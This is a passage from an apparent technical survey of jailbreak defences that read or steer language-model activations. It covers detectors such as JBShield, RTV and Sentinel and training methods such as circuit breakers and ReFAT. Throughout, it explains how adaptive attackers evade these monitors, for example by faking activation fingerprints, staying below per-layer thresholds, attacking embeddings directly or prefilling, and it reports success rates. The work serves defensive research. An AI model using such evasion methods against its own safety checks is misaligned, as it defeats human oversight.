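Weakening refusal alone failed because the toxic score stayed high and JBShield caught nearly every prompt. This fits the original claim that jailbreaks leave the signal of harm in place. The jailbreak score was easy to lower, but then the model no longer gave harmful answers. Lowering the toxic score worked about half the time, and the jailbreak score could stay high. In the last row, the jailbreak check flagged all 88 prompts and the toxic check flagged none, so JBShield caught none of them.

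Derya and Sunar report the last row as an attack success rate of 53.4% because they divide by the 88 prompts that the search produced. Divided by all 100 requests, the rate is 47%, the same as for the attack that ignored refusal. Targeting refusal as well therefore seems to have added little against the detector. On JBShield's own test requests, the combined attack succeeded with 48.4% of the prompts it produced, so the choice of test set does not explain why Zhang and colleagues reported 0%. Zhang and colleagues' paper gives few details of its adaptive attack. Most likely, the designers' own attack was too weak, as with many image classifiers.

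Recalibrating JBShield with more or fewer prompts did not help. Derya and Sunar tried 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 prompts of each kind and reran the attack against each version. The attack's success rate against the detector ranged from 43.6% to 64.1%, with no steady trend, and the toxic check never flagged a prompt. New calibration data moves the toxic direction and its threshold slightly, but an attacker who can see them can target the new values.

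The main attack succeeded with 30.7% of its prompts against the mitigation stage, and with 26.4% to 38.0% after recalibration. Mitigation helped even though the detector had missed every prompt. Derya and Sunar describe the two edits as independent, so the high jailbreak score was enough to trigger the subtraction of the jailbreak direction. Zhang and colleagues describe mitigation as starting only once the detector has flagged a prompt, in which case it would have done nothing against these attacks.

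### A fingerprint from three layers

Derya and Sunar then looked for traces of their attack elsewhere in the model. They measured how closely activations lined up with the refusal direction at layer 18 and at layer 32, the last layer. Ordinary harmless prompts stayed on one side at both layers and ordinary harmful prompts stayed on the other, but the attack prompts lay between the two groups at layer 18 and had moved towards the harmful group by layer 32.

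Their replacement for JBShield, Representation Trajectory Verification (RTV), looks for such unusual patterns. The defender first estimates a refusal direction at each of layers 18, 25 and 32, using 100 harmless and 100 harmful prompts. For each prompt, RTV computes the cosine between each of the last five tokens' activations at these layers and that layer's refusal direction. These 15 cosines are the prompt's fingerprint. The fingerprints of the harmless setup prompts form one cluster, and those of the harmful ones form another.

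RTV then measures how far a new fingerprint lies from each cluster, using the Mahalanobis distance, which takes into account how much each number usually varies and which numbers usually vary together:

$$d^2 = \boldsymbol{\delta}^\top \boldsymbol{\Sigma}^{-1} \boldsymbol{\delta}$$

Here $d$ is the distance, $\boldsymbol{\delta}$ is the fingerprint minus the cluster's average, and $\boldsymbol{\Sigma}$ is the cluster's covariance matrix, which records the variances and correlations. RTV takes the smaller of the two distances and flags the prompt if that distance exceeds a threshold that 95% of the setup prompts fall below. RTV lets a plain harmful request through because it lies near the harmful cluster, and the defender expects the model to refuse it. The defender doesn't need any examples of jailbreaks.

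A case with only two layers shows what the correlations add. Let $z_1$ and $z_2$ be a prompt's scores at the two layers, each measured in standard deviations from the average, and let $\rho$ be their correlation. The formula becomes

$$d^2 = \frac{z_1^2 - 2\rho z_1 z_2 + z_2^2}{1 - \rho^2}$$

Suppose $\rho$ is 0.9 and a prompt scores one standard deviation below average at the first layer and one above at the second. Neither score is unusual, since about a third of ordinary prompts lie at least that far from the average, so a separate check at each layer would pass the prompt. But $d^2$ is (1 + 1.8 + 1) / 0.19 = 20, which puts the prompt about 4.5 units from the average. A prompt that is one standard deviation above average at both layers is about 1.03 units away. The first prompt is farther because its scores differ by 2, while the gap between two scores this closely correlated has a standard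 deviation of about 0.45.

An attacker who faces separate checks can treat each layer on its own. To evade a detector that uses the combined distance, the attacker also has to reproduce the usual relation between the layers, which the defender has to estimate accurately. A covariance matrix for 15 numbers has 120 distinct entries, so Derya and Sunar use a standard correction that pulls noisy estimates towards a simpler matrix. Detection of the earlier attack still fell to 79% with only ten setup prompts of each kind, but was at least 97% with 20 or more.

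### How much the extra layers contributed

Derya and Sunar tested RTV on 164 prompts from their attack on JBShield, and its AUROC was 0.99. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen attack prompt gets a higher score than a randomly chosen ordinary one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. With the threshold set for 5% false alarms, RTV flagged all 164 attack prompts and 7 of 100 harmless ones. With the threshold set for 1%, it flagged 133 of the attack prompts. *Beyond AUROC* (2026), a study of detectors that read a model's activations, treats 1% as closer to what a deployed system needs, because false alarms cost money and take up analysts' time.

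Most of this success did not depend on comparing layers. With the same five tokens but only layer 18, RTV caught 160 of the 164 prompts. Adding layer 32 raised this to 163, then adding layer 25 raised it to 164, and two further layers did not help. The number of tokens mattered more, since RTV caught only 152 prompts when it used all three layers but just the last token. The attack prompts were already unusual at layer 18, where they lay between the two clusters. JBShield missed them because it checked only whether two scores were high enough, while RTV also flags scores that are unusual for either kind of ordinary prompt.

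These prompts came from an attacker who did not know about RTV. Extra layers might matter more against an attacker who does, but Derya and Sunar did not run an adaptive attack on the single-layer version. Their experiments therefore can't separate the benefit of more layers from the benefit of a better decision rule.

### The adaptive attack on RTV

They did attack the full version, using an attacker that knew everything about RTV, including the clusters and the threshold. It tried to weaken refusal while making the fingerprint look harmless. Two variants, each tried on 100 requests, succeeded on 4% and 7%. The better one used an average of 514.5 search steps per request, 13 times as many as the attack on JBShield, and most searches reached the limit of 600. The model complied in about 95% of cases, but the attack rarely got past RTV at the same time.

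Derya and Sunar attribute this to a conflict between the attacker's two aims. To get an answer, the attacker must push the layer-18 activation away from the refusal direction. To pass RTV, the attacker must make the fingerprint resemble that of a harmless prompt, which in their measurements has a positive cosine with the refusal direction at that layer. On this account, achieving one aim undoes the other, and the few attacks that worked started from requests whose activations were already close to those of harmless prompts. Successful searches for the better variant took only 181 steps on average, which is consistent with this explanation.

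However, the argument seems to mix up two sign conventions. Derya and Sunar use the standard definition of the refusal direction, the harmful average minus the harmless one, so harmful prompts must on average lie further along it than harmless prompts. Their plots show the reverse, with harmless prompts positive and harmful ones negative. With either sign, moving a prompt away from refusal at a layer also moves it towards the harmless prompts at that layer. Arditi and colleagues observed this with their jailbreak string, which made harmful requests look harmless along the refusal direction. A conflict could still arise between different layers or tokens, because the attacker has to match 15 numbers at once, but that would be a different explanation, which the experiments do not test.

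A similar doubt applies to the 7%. Derya and Sunar write that the attack moves the fingerprint towards the harmless cluster, but their printed formula rewards distance from that cluster. If this is only a misprint, it doesn't affect the result. But if the experiments followed the formula, the attacker was partly working against their own aim, and a better attack might succeed much more often.

Even at face value, the result has a narrow basis. All the experiments used Llama-3-8B, and another model would need its own choice of layers. Seven successes in 100 are compatible with a true rate between about 3% and 14%. The limit of 600 steps is arbitrary, and an attacker with more time could continue the search or restart it from a different point. The attacker also had to use real tokens. Attackers who control the input embeddings have already evaded Mahalanobis detectors that read raw activations,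 and Derya and Sunar leave open whether RTV would withstand such an attack.

RTV lets plain harmful requests through because it relies on the model to refuse them. It therefore also offers no protection if something other than the prompt stops the refusal. Prefilling, for example, leaves the prompt's activations unchanged, so RTV would treat the prompt as an ordinary harmful request and pass it. Derya and Sunar did not test this case.

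### Fluent prompts and the price of needing no examples

RTV was worse than JBShield at detecting some well-known attacks. Derya and Sunar tested it on 50 prompts from each of the nine attack methods in the JBShield paper and compared the results with that paper's figures for Llama-3-8B:

| Attack | JBShield | RTV |
|---|---|---|
| PAIR (a language model rewrites the request in fluent prose) | 77% | 58% |
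| AutoDAN (automatically evolved role-play prompts) | 97% | 72% |
| GCG (gradient-guided strings added to the request) | 98% | 88% |
| Jailbreaks that people shared online | 91% | 96% |
| Five other methods | 97–100% | 100% |
| Derya and Sunar's attack on JBShield | about 0% | 100% |

The comparison favours JBShield in one respect, because its defender had 30 examples of each attack method and set up a separate jailbreak direction for each. This assumes the defender knows which method an incoming prompt uses. RTV used one setup for everything and had seen no jailbreaks. But a defender who has examples of the common attacks would lose a good deal of protection by switching to RTV alone.

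PAIR is the most worrying case. It needs only black-box access and usually about 20 queries, so far more people can use it than a white-box search. Derya and Sunar suggest that its fluent prompts produce activations close to those of harmless requests, which would make them hard to detect with an outlier test. If so, taking the same measurement at more layers may not help much. They propose combining RTV with a check on the prompt's meaning.

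### Several layers can still give one easy target

HiddenDetect, an earlier detector, also measures similarity to refusal at several layers, but combines the results into a single score. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, attacked it with full knowledge of its design. On Llama-2-7B, 81% of the attack prompts got a harmful answer, and nearly all of those escaped detection. On Vicuna-7B, another older open model, 90% got a harmful answer and practically none were detected. They present this as a failure of single-layer monitoring, but they also describe HiddenDetect as using a set of layers. Its weakness seems to be how it combines them. An attacker who lowers the similarity to refusal at every layer lowers the combined score, and HiddenDetect doesn't check whether the pattern across layers is normal.

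Their own detector, Manifold Trajectory Kinetics, looks at the pattern across layers. It keeps a fixed collection of harmless prompts, records at each layer how a new prompt ranks among its nearest harmless neighbours, and flags the prompt if its sequence of ranks would be unusual for a harmless one. It still detected 85% of jailbreaks under adaptive attack on Vicuna-7B. On Llama-2-7B, it wrongly flagged only 2% of harmless questions that contained alarming words.

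The detector's resistance to direct optimisation may not last. The ranks it uses change in jumps, which gives a gradient-guided search little to follow, and Zhang, Zhao and colleagues count this as an advantage. Several of the image defences that Athalye and colleagues broke were also hard to optimise against directly, but this protected them only until someone designed a search that worked around it.

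### Safety signals that move through the layers

In *Quantifying Large Language Model Attacks Through the Lens of Model Cognition* (USENIX Security 2026), Liu, He and colleagues attacked single-layer and multi-layer versions of the same kind of detector, a comparison that is missing for RTV. Before building the detector, they trained a probe at every layer of several open models and tested how well each probe still recognised harmful requests after 16 kinds of rewording.

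No single layer was reliable against all of the attacks. In Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, text added before the request mostly made the harm harder to detect in later layers, while text added after it mostly affected the middle layers. Different layers rarely missed the same attacks. Liu and colleagues also compared reworded requests with the originals in Qwen2.5-7B. When the rewording changed the meaning, the cosine similarity between the two activations stayed at about 0.7 to 0.8 through the early and middle layers, then fell below 0.6 after layer 25. They infer that the model detects the harm in early layers and overrides that detection in late ones. They acknowledge that a probe can't show whether the model uses the information the probe finds, so early detection is better supported than the late override.

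Liu and colleagues' detector, Sentinel, uses five to eight layers whose probes are accurate and respond differently to the rewordings. On Llama-3.1-8B, these are layers 1, 6, 9, 11 and 20. A small classifier reads the activations of these layers together. In their tests, an attacker with full knowledge of the detector evaded a single-layer version every time, after 13.1 search steps on average. The attacker evaded the multi-layer version in at most 58% of cases, with up to 500 steps allowed. Changes that lowered the harm score in early layers often raised it in later ones.

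This is good evidence that the extra layers made evasion harder, but 58% is still a high failure rate for a detector. Liu and colleagues nevertheless conclude that Sentinel makes white-box attacks effectively infeasible, partly because of a stricter test in which the attacker also had to keep the activations close to those of a refused request. That attack always failed, but Sentinel doesn't check for this closeness, so a real attacker would have no reason to accept the restriction. The 58% also can't be compared directly with the 7% for RTV, because the search was aimed only at getting past the detector, while the RTV figure also required a harmful answer.

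Sentinel's training data are also a problem. The harmful examples were 1,000 descriptions of sexually explicit images, and the harmless ones were 1,000 cheerful sentences about life at home. A classifier trained on these may learn to treat anything unlike a home scene as harmful. Sentinel's results on a mixed set of tweets and other texts suggest that it learned this. For Llama-3.1-8B, the published precision of 0.849 and recall of 0.991 imply that Sentinel flagged about 96% of the harmless texts. Its accuracy of 84% was no better than flagging everything, because about 84% of the texts were harmful. A detector that flags nearly everything is harder to evade, though the single-layer version had the same training and still failed every time.

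### Skipping suspicious layers

In *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*, Kadali and Papalexakis (2026) reduced the activations at each layer to 20 numbers that capture the main patterns across a set of jailbreak and harmless prompts, then trained a classifier on those numbers. For a new prompt, the classifier estimates at each layer the probability that the prompt is a jailbreak. If the probability at a layer exceeds 0.7, the model skips that layer's output for that prompt.

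Kadali and Papalexakis tested this on a version of Llama-3.1-8B whose refusals someone had already removed, so that any protection would have to come from the skipping. The model gave no harmful answer to 78 of 100 jailbreak prompts that people had shared online, and it answered 94 of 100 harmless prompts normally. When they skipped only the attention blocks, those numbers fell to 61 and 92. The 78 include garbled or cut-off responses, which they counted as successful defences. They also don't report how many of the 100 jailbreak prompts would have produced harmful answers without the skipping, so it is hard to tell how much the method contributed.

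Most of the 22 failures were prompts that gave the model a persona and reinforced it throughout. Kadali and Papalexakis warn that an attack may also escape detection if it spreads its influence over many layers and affects each only weakly. Suppose ten layers each give a jailbreak probability of 0.6. None reaches the 0.7 threshold, so the model skips none of them. Yet if the ten readings were independent, and jailbreaks and harmless prompts were equally common, the combined odds would be 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1 in favour of a jailbreak. Layers are far from independent, because each passes most of its input to the next, so the true odds would be much lower. The defender would need to measure those dependencies before combining the evidence, much as RTV does with its covariance matrix.

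Kadali and Papalexakis suggest a cumulative score of this kind but have not tested one. Their experiments also did not include attacks that search for a prompt automatically, so it is unknown how well the method would work against an attacker who deliberately stays below 0.7 at every layer.

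## Circuit breakers and steering at chosen layers

In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) tried to remove a model's ability to write harmful answers, whereas a detector leaves that ability in place and tries to stop the request first. Their method trains the model so that its activations depart from their usual pattern when it starts to write something harmful, and the text usually turns into nonsense. They expected this to work even against attacks not yet invented. They reasoned that a model needs much the same internal states to write a harmful answer, whichever attack is used to get it.

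### The rerouting and retain losses

The training uses two sets of text. The first contains harmful answers, and the second contains ordinary conversations and harmless requests that sound harmful. For Llama-3-8B, the second set also contains refusals, so that the model keeps its ability to refuse. Because a model that refuses well rarely enters the states that the training has to disrupt, Zou and colleagues removed the request from some harmful examples and kept only the answer.

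A frozen copy of the original model processes the same text as the model in training. Let $\mathbf{h}$ be the original model's activation at some layer and token, and $\mathbf{h}'$ the new model's activation at the same place. Training reduces two quantities, called losses:

$$L_{\text{reroute}} = \max\big(0, \cos(\mathbf{h}', \mathbf{h})\big), \qquad L_{\text{retain}} = \lVert \mathbf{h}' - \mathbf{h} \rVert$$

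The rerouting loss applies to harmful text. It is 1 when the new activation points the same way as the old one and 0 once the two are perpendicular. If the original activation is (3, 4), a new activation of (4, 3) gives a loss of 0.96 and one of (4, −3) gives 0. The retain loss applies to harmless text and penalises any change in the activation, so the same move from (3, 4) to (4, −3) would give a loss of about 7.1. Training starts with all the weight on the rerouting loss and gradually shifts weight to the retain loss until the two count equally. It took 150 steps, or 20 minutes on one graphics processor.

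### One target layer or two

Zou and colleagues computed the rerouting loss at layers 10 and 20 of the language models and adjusted the weights of every layer up to layer 20, so this is already a multi-layer defence in the broad sense. For a model that also reads images, they targeted only layer 16 and adjusted layers 14 to 16. Attacks with manipulated images then succeeded on 14.3% of requests, down from 91.0%. They did not compare one target layer with two on the same model, so we can't tell whether the second layer helped. The two layers also aren't independent safeguards, because the same harmful examples shape both. An attacker who finds a way to harmful text that those examples didn't cover may get past both at once.

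The first results were impressive. On Llama-3-8B, attack success rates changed as follows:

| Attack | Before | With circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|
| None (plain harmful request) | 12.4% | 1.2% |
| PAIR | 18.7% | 7.5% |
| GCG | 44.5% | 2.5% |
| Prefilling | 84.9% | 3.3% |
| Editing activations to weaken refusal | 91.2% | 8.7% |
| Choosing input embeddings freely | 80.4% | 9.6% |

Mistral-7B remained more vulnerable, and PAIR still succeeded on 23.3% of requests. Refusals of ordinary requests rose from 2.2% to 6.2% on Llama and from 2.0% to 3.4% on Mistral. The prefilling result matters most when comparing circuit breakers with detectors that read only the prompt. Circuit breakers act on the answer as the model writes it, so prefilling a compliant opening doesn't bypass them.

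A much simpler defence that also monitored the model's answer did nearly as well. Zou and colleagues trained probes on one layer and stopped the model as soon as a probe flagged any token of its answer as harmful. They set the probes' thresholds so that over-refusal was about the same as with circuit breakers. On Llama, attacks succeeded 6.8% of the time against the better probe and 3.1% against circuit breakers, averaged over five tests. On Mistral, the averages were 14.3% and 11.2%. The attackers did not know about the probe, so its figures are probably too favourable. Even so, much of the benefit of circuit breakers may come from monitoring the answer instead of the prompt.

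### Attackers who choose the embeddings

The 9.6% in the last row of the table suggested a weak attack, because in other fields, attackers who could change a model's continuous inputs without limit had almost always succeeded. Schwinn and Geisler (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, improved the attack's search and tested the same two models again. The success rate rose from 9.6% to 51.7% against Llama and from 15.7% to 57.2% against Mistral. When they also gave the attacker 20 answers per request and counted any harmful one as a success, the rate reached 100% on both.

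That is 90 points above the original estimate for Llama and 84 points above it for Mistral. About half of each gap comes from the better search and the rest from the extra answers. The gain from the better search alone shows that the first test was too easy.

This attacker chooses the input embeddings directly, which usually requires a copy of the weights, whereas an ordinary user can only type text. Schwinn and Geisler call this threat unrealistically strong for proprietary models and relevant mainly to open-weight ones. Their attack also reached a 100% success rate on three models without circuit breakers, so the weakness is not specific to this defence. For a model behind a company's interface, it is more worrying that Nasr and colleagues reached a 100% success rate with adaptive prompts.

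### Contrastive training

The rerouting loss only tells harmful activations to leave their old direction. It doesn't say where they should go, and they could end up close to harmless ones. In June 2025, Simko, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Large Language Model Safety with Contrastive Representation Learning*, proposed losses that compare distances:

$$L_{\text{harmful}} = \max\big(0,\ d(\mathbf{h}'_{\text{harmful}}, \bar{\mathbf{h}}') - d(\mathbf{h}'_{\text{harmful}}, \mathbf{h}_{\text{harmful}}) + m_1\big)$$

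$$L_{\text{harmless}} = \max\big(0,\ d(\mathbf{h}'_{\text{harmless}}, \mathbf{h}_{\text{harmless}}) - d(\mathbf{h}'_{\text{harmless}}, \bar{\mathbf{h}}') + m_2\big)$$

Here $d$ is a distance, $\bar{\mathbf{h}}'$ is the average of the new harmful activations in the current batch, and $m_1$ and $m_2$ are margins that the developer chooses. Suppose a harmful activation lies 3 units from that average and 6 units from its old position, and the margin is 5. The first loss is 3 − 6 + 5 = 2, so training continues. The loss reaches zero if the activation moves to 8 units from its old position and stays 3 from the average. The first loss gathers harmful activations in a new region, while the second keeps harmless ones near their old positions and away from that region. A third term keeps the model's next-token probabilities on harmless text close to the original ones.

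Simko and colleagues applied this to the last twelve layers of Llama-3-8B (layers 20 to 31). In a second version, they borrowed from latent adversarial training, which trains a model against attacks on its activations. During training, a small network added at a randomly chosen earlier layer pushed the model toward complying, and this attack produced 30% of the harmful activations.

They then tested the models with attacks on the input embeddings. They used 41 harmful requests, kept the most harmful of six attempts at each, and scored the answers with two judge models:

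| Llama-3-8B | Success by HarmBench's judge | Success by StrongREJECT's judge |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 100% | 90% |
| Circuit breakers | 90% | 29% |
| Contrastive training | 66% | 12% |
| Contrastive training with attacks | 76% | 5% |

Simko and colleagues emphasise an improvement from 29% to 5%, which comes from the second judge and amounts to a drop from 12 requests to 2. They found that HarmBench's judge often counts an answer as harmful because of its first few words, even if the rest is nonsense. Circuit breakers should produce answers that start coherently and then become nonsense, so StrongREJECT's judge is probably the better guide to what the attacker gains. Schwinn and Geisler used HarmBench's judge, which casts some doubt on the 100% they reported, but they read 20 answers themselves and found that the judge had mislabelled only one.

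The method's other headline result, a fall from 14% to 0% against a strong search for prompts, was measured with HarmBench's judge on the version trained without attacks. The version trained with attacks scored 4% on that test, so neither version achieved both headline figures.

The comparison versions also help separate the effect of the layers from that of the loss. In one version, Simko and colleagues removed the new terms and used a loss much like that of circuit breakers, apparently still at the last twelve layers. Averaged over six attack set-ups, 38% of attacks succeeded according to HarmBench's judge, compared with 39% for the original circuit breakers. When they restored the term that gathers harmful activations, the figure fell to 23%. So the improvement probably came from changing the loss rather than from training at more and later layers.

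Contrastive training narrows the gap that Schwinn and Geisler found, but doesn't close it. Attacks succeeded much more often on Mistral-7B than on Llama, and on Mistral-7B contrastive training was only slightly better than circuit breakers. Simko and colleagues acknowledge that more attempts per request might raise the attacks' success rates. The defence reduced ordinary ability only slightly. The score on school mathematics problems fell from 75.4% to 74.9% with the stronger version, whereas RepBend, a related method that also retrains a model's activations, lowered it to 49.1%.

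### An edit at layer 12

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SafeInt*, left the model's weights alone and learned a small edit for one layer. They started from the observation that jailbreak prompts, plain harmful requests and harmless requests have distinguishable activations from about layer 10 onwards. The model refuses plain harmful requests, so the edit should make a jailbreak look like one. At the last token of the prompt, SafeInt replaces the activation $\mathbf{h}$ with

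$$\tilde{\mathbf{h}} = \mathbf{h} + \mathbf{U}^\top(\mathbf{W}\mathbf{h} + \mathbf{b} - \mathbf{U}\mathbf{h})$$

The rows of $\mathbf{U}$ are a few perpendicular directions of length one, so $\mathbf{U}\mathbf{h}$ lists the activation's components along them. The edit replaces those components with $\mathbf{W}\mathbf{h} + \mathbf{b}$ and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. For example, the activation (2, 1) has a component of 2 along the single direction (0.6, 0.8). If $\mathbf{W}\mathbf{h} + \mathbf{b}$ gives 7, the edit adds 5 × (0.6, 0.8) and the result is (5, 5). In the earlier worked example, (2, 1) was the harmless average and (5, 5) the harmful one, so this edit would make a jailbreak that had hidden its harm look harmful again. If $\mathbf{W}\mathbf{h} + \mathbf{b}$ gives 2, the activation doesn't change. Because the size of the edit depends on the prompt, SafeInt needs no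 separate detector.

The edit acts at layer 12, but Wu and colleagues trained it on its effects at later layers. In Vicuna-7B, they trained it to make jailbreaks resemble plain harmful requests at every layer from 15 to the last. In Llama-2-7B, which already refused more reliably, they used only the last layer. Another term in the training objective kept the activations of harmless and plain harmful requests close to their original values. Protection in Vicuna weakened somewhat when the comparison started at later layers and so covered fewer of them, which suggests that an edit at one layer can benefit from training on its effects at many.

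On Vicuna, SafeInt lowered the success rate of GCG from 90% to 0%, of TAP (in which a language model repeatedly rewrites the request) from 84% to 8%, and of requests translated into other languages from 30% to 4%. The only jailbreaks in its training data came from GCG, so the protection carried over to other methods. Vicuna's score on a test of conversation fell only from 5.21 to 5.09.

In the adaptive test, the attacker ran GCG and AutoDAN with access to the defended Vicuna. On two test sets of 50 requests each, GCG never succeeded, and AutoDAN succeeded on three requests in one set and none in the other. This is better evidence than replaying old prompts, because the searches could respond to the defended model's behaviour. But both attacks kept their usual aims and were not designed to exploit the edit. Wu and colleagues also did not repeat TAP, which had the highest remaining success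 rate, or try attacks on the embeddings. Even zero successes in 50 is compatible with a true rate of about 7%. SafeInt still needs testing by outsiders, since JBShield's designers reported similarly low figures before Derya and Sunar got past it about half the time.

### Changing 5% of the coordinates

*Jailbreak Antidote* is narrow in a different way. Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreak Antidote*, steered a model at several layers but changed only a few coordinates at each. At every chosen layer, they collected activations for harmful and harmless prompts and found the direction $\mathbf{d}$ along which these varied most. The defence then shifts the activation at the prompt's last token:

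$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} + \alpha\,(\mathbf{d} \odot \mathbf{m})$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the strength of the shift. The mask $\mathbf{m}$ is 1 at the coordinates where $\mathbf{d}$ is largest in absolute value and 0 elsewhere, and $\odot$ multiplies matching coordinates. If the direction is (0.7, 0.1, 0.7, −0.1) and the mask keeps half the coordinates, the shift follows (0.7, 0, 0.7, 0), which retains 98% of the direction's squared length. Real safety directions are also uneven, with a few large coordinates and many small ones. Llama-3-8B has 4,096 coordinates in its residual stream, so a mask that keeps 5% of them keeps about 205 at each chosen layer. Shen and colleagues call these coordinates neurons, though that term usually refers to coordinates inside the feed-forward blocks.

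Changing 5% of the coordinates gave almost the same balance between safety and usefulness as changing all of them. Strong shifts of all coordinates made the model much less useful on ordinary requests, while shifting only 0.5% of them did little for safety. Choosing the largest coordinates worked better than choosing random ones in most comparisons. These results support narrow edits as a way to limit side effects. Refusal may still depend on more than 5% of the coordinates, because later layers can spread a small shift to many others.

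Across ten kinds of attack, the defence raised the share of harmful requests blocked from 68.9% to 99.4% on Llama-3-8B and from 61.4% to 100% on Llama-3-70B. On Llama-3.1-8B, the share rose only from 63.1% to 78.0%. A judge rated the defended models' answers to ordinary instructions about equal to those of the original models. Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-1.5-7B, two quite different models, have identical published safety scores for every defence, so those results need checking.

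These results come from established attack methods, not from one designed against the shift, so they are weaker evidence than SafeInt's results of resistance to adaptive attacks. They also include another test of circuit breakers, which alone raised the share of attacks blocked on Llama-3-8B from 68.9% to 77.0%. Combining them with Jailbreak Antidote raised it to 99.6%.

### A gate that decides once per prompt

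Jailbreak Antidote applies its shift to every prompt, including harmless ones. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, Bosco and Srinivasan (2026) used a detector to decide when to steer. They worked mainly with Falcon-Mamba-7B, a state-space model, which carries information forward in a running summary of the text instead of using attention. A probe at one layer classifies the prompt once. If the probe flags the prompt as harmful, the method adds a refusal direction to the outputs of several layers throughout the answer. The method doesn't run the probe again during the answer, because text that follows a flagged prompt also tends to look harmful and would keep triggering it.

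How they estimated the direction mattered more than where they added it. A direction estimated from a layer's own output, before that output joined the residual stream, produced coherent refusals. At the same strength, a direction estimated from the stream itself produced broken text. The judge counted this text as compliance, which gave an attack success rate of 100%. Kadali and Papalexakis counted garbled answers as successful defences, so figures from the two studies can't be compared directly.

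With the better direction, the gate lowered the success rate of prefix injection, which asks the model to begin with a compliant phrase, from 98.0% to 5.0%. It lowered the rate for requests framed as fiction from 87.0% to 16.5%, and for persona role-play from 81.5% to 30.0%. The persona role-play rate was also 30.0% when Bosco and Srinivasan steered every prompt without using the probe, so the remaining successes were due to weak steering rather than missed detections. Adding a second direction to suppress the persona lowered the rate to 17.5%, but this did not work on two models with other architectures.

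The probe prevented unnecessary refusals on requests that resembled its training data. Steering every prompt made the model refuse 86.0% of these harmless requests that sounded harmful, while the gated model refused 12.0%, the same as the undefended one. On a harder set from another source, the gated model refused 46.3%. A system that returned a fixed refusal whenever the probe fired refused 47.5% and stopped attacks about as well as the gated model. Bosco and Srinivasan conclude that the steering adds no protection of its own and present the gate mainly as evidence that different architectures represent refusal in a similar way.

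They also tested attackers who searched for prompts that would beat the defence. On Falcon-Mamba, the probe flagged all 100 prompts from one such attack, which succeeded on 1.0% of requests. This was an easy test, because the attack succeeded on only 15.0% even without the defence. In a separate experiment, an attack on the complete system of probe and gate raised the success rate from 3.7% to 15.3%, while a similar attack on steering without a probe failed, so the probe was the weak point. On another model, RWKV-6, a well-known role-play prompt lowered the probe's detection rate from 100% to zero without any search.

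### Steering without a fixed safety direction

In November 2026, Dang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TERM*, replaced the fixed direction with an adjustment of the model's own computation. Their method watches how widely the model spreads its attention at one layer. If it gives token $i$ a share $p_i$ of its attention, over $n$ tokens, the spread is

$$H = -\frac{1}{\log n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i \log p_i$$

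This is 0 when all the attention goes to one token and 1 when every token gets an equal share. With four tokens and the attention split equally between two of them, it is 0.5. TERM compares the spread during the answer with the spread at the end of the prompt and keeps a running score $C$ between 0 and 1, which rises when attention stays more diffuse than before. It then changes how much the layer adds to the residual stream:

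$$\tilde{\mathbf{h}}_{\text{out}} = \mathbf{h}_{\text{in}} + \omega\,(\mathbf{h}_{\text{out}} - \mathbf{h}_{\text{in}}), \qquad \omega = \max(-1,\ 1 - \beta C)$$

The constant $\beta$ sets the sensitivity. Suppose the stream enters the layer at (2, 1) and the layer would normally add (3, 4), so that the stream leaves at (5, 5). With $\omega$ at 0.5, the stream leaves at (3.5, 3). With $\omega$ at −1, the layer's contribution reverses and the stream leaves at (−1, −3). The direction of the change depends on what the layer would normally add, so it can differ from prompt to prompt.

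Across seven kinds of attack, TERM raised the share of harmful requests blocked from 38% to 97% on Llama-3.1-8B and from 30% to 89% on Gemma-2-9B. Over-refusal fell below the undefended models' rates, from 5.6% to 1.4% on Llama. Reversing the layer's contribution was essential, because a version that could only shrink it blocked 42%. A version without the comparison to the prompt blocked 94% but refused 78% of harmless requests. The benefit varied widely between models. On Qwen3-1.7B the share blocked rose from 45% to 87%, but on the larger Qwen3-8B only from 67% to 68%.

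Dang and colleagues also tested Jailbreak Antidote on the same attacks. On Llama-3.1-8B it blocked 77%, close to the 78% its designers reported. On Gemma-2-9B it blocked 42%, compared with 78% in the original tests, and it stopped almost no requests written in code or in other languages. The original tests used a different set of attacks, which may account for much of the difference.

Dang and colleagues leave adaptive attacks and attacks spread over several conversation turns to future work. TERM gives an attacker no fixed safety direction to suppress, but its warning signal comes from one layer. An attacker who knows that layer could look for prompts that produce a harmful answer while keeping the model's attention concentrated. They chose the layer partly by how well the spread of attention separated harmful requests from school mathematics problems. The two sets of prompts differ in much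 more than harmfulness, so the signal may depend on features of the text that an attacker can change without changing the request.

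## Fail-closed alignment and refusal along several directions

If a model stops refusing once it loses a single direction, its developers can train it to refuse without that direction. ReFAT, the method in *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training* (Yu, Do and colleagues, 2025), does this. Yu and colleagues first studied successful jailbreaks of Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B. GCG, PAIR, AutoDAN and prompts shared online all moved the models' activations roughly opposite to the refusal direction. When the researchers reran the successful prompts with the component along that direction reset to its average for plain harmful requests, the attacks rarely succeeded. This fits the idea that jailbreaks work by suppressing the refusal direction, but it doesn't prove it, because pushing activations along that direction makes models refuse even harmless requests.

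### Training without the refusal direction

ReFAT imitates such an attack during training. For a harmful request $x$ and the refusal $y$ that the model should give, the training loss is

$$L_{\text{harmful}} = -p \log P(y \mid x,\ \text{directions removed}) - (1-p) \log P(y \mid x)$$

The first term rewards the model for refusing when its refusal direction is removed, and the second rewards it for refusing under normal conditions. Yu and colleagues set $p$ to 0.5, so the two terms count equally. They estimated a separate direction for each layer and re-estimated all of them every four steps, because training keeps changing the activations. Another term trains the model to answer harmless requests. The finished model runs with no directions removed.

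The success rate of attacks that remove the refusal direction fell from 53% to 10% on Llama, from 86% to 21% on Mistral and from 93% to 19% on Gemma. Protection against jailbreak prompts also improved. On Llama, for example, PAIR's success rate fell from 30% to 12%. The GCG prompts that still worked often got the model to switch to another language or slang, which is very different from the plain English instructions Yu and colleagues had used to estimate the direction.

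Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Surface Alignment*, changed two things in a method they call DeepRefusal. They estimated one direction $\hat{\mathbf{r}}$ in advance and kept it fixed, and they removed it at random places:

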